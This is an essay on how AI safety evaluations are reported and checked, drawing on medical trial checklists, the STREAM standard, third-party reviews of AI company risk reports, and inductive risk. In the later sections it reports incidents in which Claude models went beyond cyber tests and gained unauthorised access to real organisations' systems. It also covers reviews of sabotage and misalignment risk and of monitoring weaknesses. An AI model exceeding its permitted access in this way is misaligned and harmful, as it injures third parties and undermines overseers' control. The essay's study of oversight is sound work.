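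The Swedish trial involved real patients and radiologists, and a clinician will rightly give it more weight, but none of its figures measures deaths. Detection at screening is a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it arrives sooner or happens more often. Surrogates can mislead. Some drugs seemed to protect patients after a heart attack because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but a 1989 trial found that they made patients more likely to die.

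The mammography percentages show that a surrogate can improve much more than the outcome it stands for. They imply that screening in the ordinary group caught about 282 cancers for every 100 that surfaced before the next round. In an AI group of the same size, screening would have caught about 363, and 88 would have surfaced before the next round. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 80 more cancers, but only about 12 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining 70 or so were probably caught early enough to matter. Others may have been growing so slowly that finding them years later, or never, would have made no difference. Telling them apart would take longer follow-up, and cancers between screenings are themselves only a surrogate for deaths.

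Tests for dangerous capabilities rely entirely on surrogates, because the outcome they try to predict is an attack, and it would be unacceptable to wait for enough attacks to check the predictions. A score on the Virology Capabilities Test resembles a model's accuracy on stored scans. Novices' success with a harmless virus in the Active Site trial is a closer surrogate, rather like detection in live screening. SecureBio's proposed "correlates of uplift" would show how well test scores predict laboratory results, but researchers could not check those results against attacks the way doctors can eventually check detection against deaths.

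### How researchers negotiated CONSORT-AI

Liu and colleagues wanted a list that clinicians, statisticians and computer scientists would all accept, so they built it through surveys and votes. They first went through the published trials and an earlier review of AI that reads medical images, noting details specific to AI that a reader would need. After consulting other experts, they had 29 candidate items.

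In September 2019 they invited 169 people to rate the items in an online survey, including doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators, company staff, lawyers, funders and patients. The 103 who replied scored each item from 1 (not important) to 9 (critical), and 91 people answered a second round. Respondents also proposed 12 more items.

In January 2020, 31 of the participants met for two days in Birmingham, England, and went through all 41 items. They saw how each had scored in the survey, argued about the wording, and voted anonymously on electronic keypads. The organisers had decided beforehand that an item needed 80% of the votes to pass. One item, on how researchers deal with poor or missing data, failed with 77%. After a long discussion the group reworded it, and it passed with 97%. The group also discussed AI systems that keep learning while in use, but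 left them out because healthcare had no real examples yet. Another 34 people tried out the draft, which led only to changes in wording.

The outcome was CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020. A companion list, SPIRIT-AI, covers protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial starts. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* explains that the same steering group developed both lists at the same time.

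CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the ordinary CONSORT list:

- The title or abstract must say that the trial involves AI and what type of model it is, and must state what the AI is for (two items).
- The introduction must explain where the AI fits into patients' care and who will use it.
- The methods must give the entry criteria for patients and, separately, for data, since a patient may qualify while her scan is too poor for the system to read (two items).
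- They must also explain how the researchers fitted the system into each trial site.
- Six items describe the AI at work: its version, how the researchers obtained and selected its data, what they did about bad data, what part people played in handling the data and what skill that took, what the system produced, and how its output affected decisions.
- The results must include an analysis of the system's errors, or a reason for not doing one.
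- The paper must say whether and how outsiders can get access to the system or its code.

No item on the checklist sets a minimum accuracy or requires a benefit to patients. A computer scientist can look up the AI's version and how bad data was handled, and a clinician can look up what the doctors did with the output, without agreeing on what matters most. This makes the checklist what Star and Griesemer call a boundary object. Some items also address a complaint from journal editors at the meeting, who said that papers often arrived without the details about the AI itself.

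### A standard for each stage

CONSORT-AI applies only to randomised trials, and most medical AI never reaches one. Other groups have written lists for the earlier stages:

| Standard | What it governs | The question at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building and checking a model that predicts illness or its course | How well does it predict, on recorded cases? |
| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | How often does it agree with the best available diagnosis? |
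| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use with live patients | Do staff use it safely and as intended? |
| SPIRIT-AI | The protocol for a trial | What will the researchers do and measure? |
| CONSORT-AI | The report of a trial | Did the people treated with AI do better? |

The order reflects a new agreement between the two camps. Accuracy on stored data is proper evidence at an early stage but poor evidence for later questions. Microsoft's study belongs near the accuracy stage despite its lifelike cases, and the mammography trial belongs in the last row. Someone who wants to use Microsoft's system in a hospital can see from the table which kinds of study are still missing.

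Frontier AI has no complete set of this kind. STREAM, the 2025 standard described below, covers benchmarks, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for trials. DECIDE-AI covers the stage in which researchers watch a few real users before they pay for a large trial. The Los Alamos team did roughly this with its ten volunteers.

### Do authors follow the lists?

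Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. The typical trial reported 90% of the items, counting both the original CONSORT items and those added for AI. The ten trials that reported using CONSORT-AI had a median of 96%, compared with 84% for trials that mentioned no guideline. Careful researchers may be more likely both to use a checklist and to write a thorough paper, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it.

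Average compliance with the checklist was 90%, but only 20% of the trials stated which version of the algorithm they had tested. Without that information, a hospital cannot know whether it is buying the product that worked, and later researchers cannot repeat the test.

A stricter review of newer systems found much worse reporting. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports published up to April 2026, nearly all of them on large language models. Nine cited CONSORT-AI. The two reviews compare as follows on the eight items for which both found gaps or disagreed sharply:

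| What authors must report | Medical AI of all kinds (65 trials) | Generative AI (74 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the system | 20% | 23% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 42% |
| How they handled poor data | 63% | 0% |
| Entry criteria for data | 74% | 4% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 36% |
| How they obtained and selected data | 97% | 12% |
| People's part in handling data | 97% | 34% |
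| How the system fitted into the trial site | 98% | 28% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Ko and colleagues split each item into several questions and counted it as reported only if the paper answered all of them. To get credit for reporting the version, for example, a paper also had to say whether the version had changed during the trial. Martindale and colleagues counted items that did not apply as successes, while Ko and colleagues excluded them from the calculation. Two honest reviewers can therefore rate the same field well or badly depending on their scoring rules, much as the choice of baseline can change an uplift ratio.

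The rest of the difference comes partly from a poor fit between the list and the technology. "Poor-quality data" makes sense for a blurred scan but is hard to apply to a question that a patient types into a chatbot. CONSORT-AI also has no item for the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, or for the settings that control its answers, and a researcher needs both to repeat the trial. Experts negotiated the list in 2019 and early 2020, before such chatbots were in wide use. Ko and colleagues want an extension of the list to cover them.

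Checklists for earlier stages have also had a slow start. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared the abstracts of 214 orthopaedic prediction studies from before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from the 18 months after it. Nearly all named a performance measure, but none in either group met all four items checked. Few abstracts gave confidence intervals or named the study's registry. Eighteen months is a short time in medical publishing, and abstracts have little room, so this is weak evidence that the standard has failed, though it does show that publishing a standard changes little by itself.

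### Have checklists made the trials better?

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published fuller reports on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict level the reviewers had chosen. The clearest difference was in allocation concealment, which means hiding the next patient's group from the staff who enrol patients, so that they cannot steer sicker patients into a particular group. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately. None of the evaluations assigned journals at random, so the endorsing journals may have published fuller reports because they had better editors. Three of the paper's five authors disclosed that they had led the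 development of CONSORT.

More recently, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, had a language model read 21,041 trial reports. The share of CONSORT items reported rose from 27% in papers published before 1990 to 57% in those published since 2010. The increase coincides with successive versions of the checklist, but other rules, such as compulsory trial registration, took effect over the same years. Papers still leave out important details, and across the whole period only 16% described how the researchers had concealed the allocation. People checked the model's judgements on 70 papers and found 81% fully correct, so the trend is more reliable than any one figure.

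*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised experiments, run with medical journals, on whether reminding reviewers gets authors to comply with reporting guidelines. For half of the manuscripts, reviewers received an email listing the ten most important and most neglected guideline items and asking them to check each one. In the first experiment, the published trial reports covered 69.3% of those items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. In the second, on trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was significant, and the confidence intervals exclude gains above eight percentage points.

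The evidence above concerns how trials are reported, and it is harder to tell whether the trials themselves improved. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021) used software to estimate the risk of bias in trials published since 1966. Between the early 1990s and 2010–2018, the risk from poor allocation concealment fell from 63% to 51%, and the risk from faulty randomisation from 54% to 36%. The risk from graders knowing which treatment a patient had received fell slightly, from 57% to 52%, but the risk from patients and staff knowing the treatment has grown since 2000.

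Part of that improvement may be in how researchers describe trials rather than in how they run them. The software put "high" and "unclear" risk in a single category, so a team that had always randomised properly could move from "unclear" to "low" just by starting to say so. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* found that "unclear" ratings did decline slightly over the CONSORT years. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* counted high risk separately in 4,715 trials and found that the share at high risk did not fall significantly on any measure in five decades, though acupuncture may be an unusual field. Overall, there is moderately good evidence that checklists led to fuller papers, but only weak evidence that they led to sounder trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the latest revision of the list, describes the reporting of trials as inadequate.

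### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies the idea to the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Researchers from Stanford University and groups including GovAI, METR and SecureBio developed it from an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti. The three lead authors each wrote a version separately, then merged them and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Five people tested a late draft on two real reports to see whether they would reach similar scores.

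This was quicker than the process behind CONSORT-AI, and the outside experts had less power. They could comment, but nobody voted and no item needed 80% support. The authors decided what to keep, and they describe the result as a first version that will need updating. Huvila's point about boundary objects also applies here, because people who build and review evaluations wrote the list that others may use to judge a company.

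STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the report must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat model the test informs, what its scores could prove, and a sample question |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, how the test-makers wrote and checked the answers, and who or what graded them |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance |
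| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human test-takers were and how they did, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the company concluded, from what evidence, and how sure it was |

STREAM's elicitation items cover the prompts, tools and settings that CONSORT-AI leaves out. Its baseline items let developers compare a less capable model with a stronger one instead of with people. STREAM warns that repeated comparisons of this kind can hide a rise in capability, the problem that arose with Meta's and Reflection AI's downloadable models.

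One criterion in the first category requires a company's report to state, at a minimum, whether any result on the test would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full marks, the report must also give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether the company chose them before it ran the test. STREAM illustrates this with an invented company that announces in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only slight evidence for the skill and would lead to more testing, because the questions are multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work. A weapons scholar and a model evaluator could both accept that interpretation, though they would not both accept the score by itself.

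Under another criterion, in the last category, the report must say whether the people who ran the tests disagreed about what the results meant. For full marks, it must also summarise the disagreement and how the company dealt with it. In STREAM's invented example, three of eight team members object to the risk rating. One was more worried by what she had seen during a trial with people than by its numerical result, and another thought the red-teaming was too short. The company puts the matter to three outside experts, who split two to one. Readers of such a report would learn how secure the conclusion was, much as readers of an IPCC report learn how far the experts agreed. The people who know the tests best would also be able to record their doubts in public, which they otherwise have no way to do.

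The remaining criteria on interpretation require a company to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, predict how far the model might improve after release, and say how long its safety team had to consider the results.

STREAM does not cover red-teaming or trials with people. An appendix explains that the 28 criteria leave out questions such trials raise, such as whether participants had days or months to learn and whether a harmless organism was a fair substitute for a dangerous one. In the meantime, it refers researchers to CONSORT and SPIRIT. Those checklists are a good start, but they were designed for trials with patients and a treatment that stays the same. The gap matters because companies sometimes rely on their own trials. For example, Anthropic's study of whether AI helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon falls outside the standard. In 2026, *Principles and Guidelines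 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* still described STREAM as a standard for benchmarks only.

### How three model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three members of the STREAM team, applied STREAM to reports from the spring of 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers separately scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and all three then settled the differences. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

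Results varied even within one report. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Companies could improve a good deal just by adopting each other's practices. A report that combined the best practices from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria.

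No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what results would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last omission would trouble a trial methodologist most, because a company that never says what would count against its model's safety can draw the same conclusion from any result.

Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has one correct answer per question. Those scores suggest no progress, but on the all-or-nothing version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, but a reader who did not know the test would not have realised that the easier format might hide a difference. SecureBio published its recommendation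 only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini was ahead of human experts on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three, which makes the same results look far more serious. However, the virology comparison is unfair because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did, as a note under the chart acknowledges. Even people who were demonstrating good reporting found it hard to compare model and human scores fairly.

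All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and cannot show whether companies follow the standard. To find out, someone would have to score later reports the same way, preferably someone who did not help write the standard.

### A weak test, fully disclosed

A company could satisfy all 28 criteria with a poor test. Suppose it gives a model an easy multiple-choice biology quiz and fully reports the number of questions, the graders, the prompts, the confidence interval and the human baseline. The quiz would still reveal little about whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory. STREAM says that a report can meet the standard even when its evaluations are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise call complete reporting in medicine necessary but not sufficient for rigorous research.

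The usual reply is that disclosure lets other people find the flaw. If Anthropic had published the scale for its bioweapon-planning study, Ho and Berg could have quickly checked whether anyone could reach the threshold. Disclosure may also lead teams to design better tests. Teams that must publish what would have changed their minds have a reason to decide this in advance, and having to describe their human baseline gives them a reason to recruit a credible one. The medical studies of bias offer little evidence for this second effect, though it is still reasonable to hope for it.

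The reply also depends on readers understanding that the score measures only reporting. STREAM plots its scores on a coloured chart, and a manager who sees a mostly dark blue row may take it for a safety certificate. The scores could also create bad incentives, because a company that documents an easy quiz in full will outscore one that runs a harder test and describes it in part. A trial with human volunteers, which may be the best evidence a company has, earns no points.

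Medicine deals with this by assessing each trial's reporting and its risk of bias separately. CONSORT covers whether the report states what was done, and reviewers then use a different tool to judge whether those methods were likely to bias the result. AI evaluators have the beginnings of a second tool. The 33 trial guidelines can serve as one for experiments with people, and RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* includes a checklist for running tests well. If a reviewer published a quality rating beside each STREAM score, readers could see that the easy quiz was reported candidly but had little relevance.

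Getting AI companies to follow a reporting checklist may be harder than getting medical researchers to do so. A medical journal can refuse a paper that lacks a completed checklist, though most of the journals in Martindale and colleagues' review did not ask for CONSORT-AI. An AI company publishes its own model report, usually on the day it releases the model, and no editor can send the report back. The company may have good reasons to withhold some details, and STREAM gives it credit for these if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them. But if the company leaves out a detail for convenience, the only penalty is a lower score from anyone who chooses to score the report.

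## Who can check evidence that is secret or held by a company?

STREAM allows an independent body to vouch for details that a company withholds. The body can do this only if the company gives it access and it is free to describe its findings in public. In late 2026 AI companies were letting outsiders see much more than before, but mostly on terms that the companies could change.

### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

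Scientists normally publish enough of their methods and data for a rival to find their mistakes, because people tend to overlook their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, but only because they were preparing material to share with METR, an outside organisation. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

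The best argument for secrecy is that some evaluation results are information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information that can cause harm when it spreads. A full report on a biology evaluation might explain where attempts usually fail and how to correct them. Nobody can withdraw such a report once it is published, and a hostile reader may need only one missing step. Biologists have also debated whether to publish such details. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key methods out of two papers on bird flu viruses that researchers had made transmissible between ferrets. By the end of March 2012 the board had changed its mind and supported publishing revised versions, though its members were split over one of them.

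Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can be genuine, but a company could also give them to hide a result that was merely embarrassing, and a reader who cannot see the result cannot tell which reason is the real one.

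Evaluators would need more than published information. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers can assess misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous capabilities. Testers may need a version without safety training, or permission to retrain the model. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. This supports giving a few testers deep access, but the argument holds only while the company can stop attackers from stealing the model. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that information about hostile states' capabilities is classified, so most testers cannot know how good the strongest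 attackers are.

### Private questions and public assurances

Evaluators can keep a test private and publish little more than the scores, as SecureBio does with the Virology Capabilities Test. This protects hazardous questions and helps keep the answers out of training data. But if the evaluators run the test through a company's own service, the company receives every question, and they have to trust it not to train on them. If the company runs the test itself, readers have to trust the score it reports. In both cases, most virologists cannot check the answer key for errors.

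Third-party attestation is a partial remedy. An outside body reads the withheld material and states publicly what it saw and whether it supports the company's claim. The statement is most useful when it specifies what readers are missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, METR knew of no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions, so readers know they have most of the evidence that mattered to METR.

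Apollo Research has negotiated more complicated terms with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Without that right, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had refused or Apollo had nothing to report.

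### Government institutes as go-betweens

Government staff can get clearance to read secret intelligence about attackers and can also ask companies for unreleased models. Few private evaluators can do both, which is the best reason to have a public body act as a boundary organisation between companies, scientists and the security services.

The UK's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has recruited researchers from universities and AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies have voluntarily given it access to their models, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. AISI publishes results such as those for Zero Energy but keeps many details of its methods confidential.

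AISI has also published an account of one of its own tests going wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this on 4 August 2026 and no longer tests that way. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations, so outsiders could compare the tester's account with the developer's, which they can rarely do. Neither account required AISI to publish a dangerous method.

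The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year, it and the British institute published joint tests of a Claude model and of OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names that year as their governments emphasized national security more. Although they are independent of the companies they test, they are not independent of their governments, which matters when an American agency assesses a Chinese competitor.

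An international network of these institutes, with ten founding members including the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first joint test used Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so no company had to grant access. Such exercises show whether different testers get the same result from the same model, much like the early comparisons of climate models. They are less useful for checking evidence that a company holds. The Livermore coordinating group could give every climate scientist the output of every centre's model, but no such archive exists for unreleased AI models.

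### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission received in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties.

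California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | The Code normally requires it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified tester | Not required, but the company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
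| What officials receive | A detailed report on each model | Summaries of the risks from the company's internal use of its models, and reports of serious incidents |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Secrecy | The company may remove sensitive details from the summaries | The company must describe and justify redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years |
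| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

A company can therefore comply with SB 53 without letting any outsider test its model, as long as it discloses this. The European rules go further by letting the Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This is the closest AI equivalent to an OPCW inspection.

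Congress may yet override part of California's SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The draft would have displaced significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, and said it had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

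### What METR could see in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone beyond these requirements by publishing risk reports and asking METR to review them. The practice began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released with one internal review and one from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it read five passages that the public version left out.

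Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most instructive case. Its first part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions. This differs from misuse by an attacker, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking the evidence. The report's contents list sets out eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

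In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the models' training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

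Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers were also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and saw only the examples the company had chosen to include. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. After the company commented, METR made only minor changes to the wording and some improvements to the method. The veto power may still have made the reviewers more cautious, but the review's bluntness suggests that any such effect was small.

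Saying only that METR agreed can also mislead. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but probably would not have agreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests of the model. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a small error of the kind that outside reviewers are good at catching. METR published its review of the original report along with an updated review, so its criticism remained public after Anthropic made corrections.

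On 15 October, Anthropic changed the terms, giving six METR employees access to its internal tools much like that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company gave up its veto over what they publish. It kept the right to require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

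Three weeks later, two publications showed how much that right can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that the redactions were important, and it listed the evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

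Readers did learn that Anthropic's public report had sounded more certain than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not doubled its pace. In private, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to doubling, and nobody outside the company could have known this without seeing the private version.

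### Time, money and friendships

Outside testers usually have little time before a release. SecureBio, for example, had under three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut some safety testing from months to days, and OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation helps with question sets, but outside experts still need time to investigate strange results. Evaluators who work inside a company can start before a model is finished, which may be the most practical benefit of the new arrangements.

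*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also include a period in which it can fix problems before they publish. Software makers get such a period too. It makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a model is not ready for release, because the public might hear of it only after the release.

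Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. Besides Apollo, it includes METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group Transluce. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to the group's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors.

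OpenAI says each assessor gets the access its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model. Limiting access this way reduces the risk of leaks but also gives OpenAI a large say in what outsiders can examine. All four pilots focus on alignment and safeguards, so they add little to the evidence on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

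Money and personal ties can compromise outside testers even when their access is good. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

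Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such rules are not enough. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

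METR's reviews are reasonable evidence against the first complaint, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments in public. They do not resolve the other two. Six people cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts, and when Anthropic searched its own transcripts, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can tell METR to leave, because METR is there by invitation.

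## How much evidence is enough to act?

Two people with full access to the same transcripts and trial results can still disagree about whether to release a model if one wants proof that it is dangerous before restricting it and the other wants proof that it is safe before releasing it. More access will not settle this disagreement about the burden of proof.

### The cost of being wrong

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and Rudner thought the decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting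 a hypothesis inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that scientists could avoid these judgements by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. Heather Douglas, who revived the debate in 2000, pointed out that scientists start making these judgements before they have a probability to report. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Calling doubtful growths malignant produces more false alarms, and calling them benign misses more cancers. Experts who grade a half-plausible attack plan face the same choice.

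Douglas also limited the role of values. The harm an error would cause can justify demanding more or less evidence for a claim, but not believing the claim. A safety team can therefore add safeguards on weak evidence, as long as it does not describe the evidence as strong.

### A rule for deciding

The simplest rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that acting would avert, and C is the cost of acting. Put another way, the probability has to exceed C ÷ L.

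Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experts have studied the same trials of a new model. Both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help someone carry out an attack in the next year. Both also think the attack would cause $100 billion in damage and that safeguards would prevent it, so the safeguards have an expected benefit of $100 million. The first expert counts only the engineers and computing power the safeguards need, which cost $40 million, and decides to add them. The second also counts the work biologists would lose when the safeguards refused legitimate questions, which brings the cost to $250 million, and decides against them.

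The first expert would act at any probability above 0.04%, and the second only above 0.25%. A new trial that raised their shared estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% would change neither decision. They disagree about how much harm it does to refuse biologists' questions, but they could spend months arguing about the quality of the trial instead.

The loss averted is easy to overstate. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, safeguards on this one avert little loss. If most novices can complete the work without AI, the world is more dangerous, but the case for restricting the model is weaker. The rule also treats a sure loss of $100 million as equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion. Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would act sooner.

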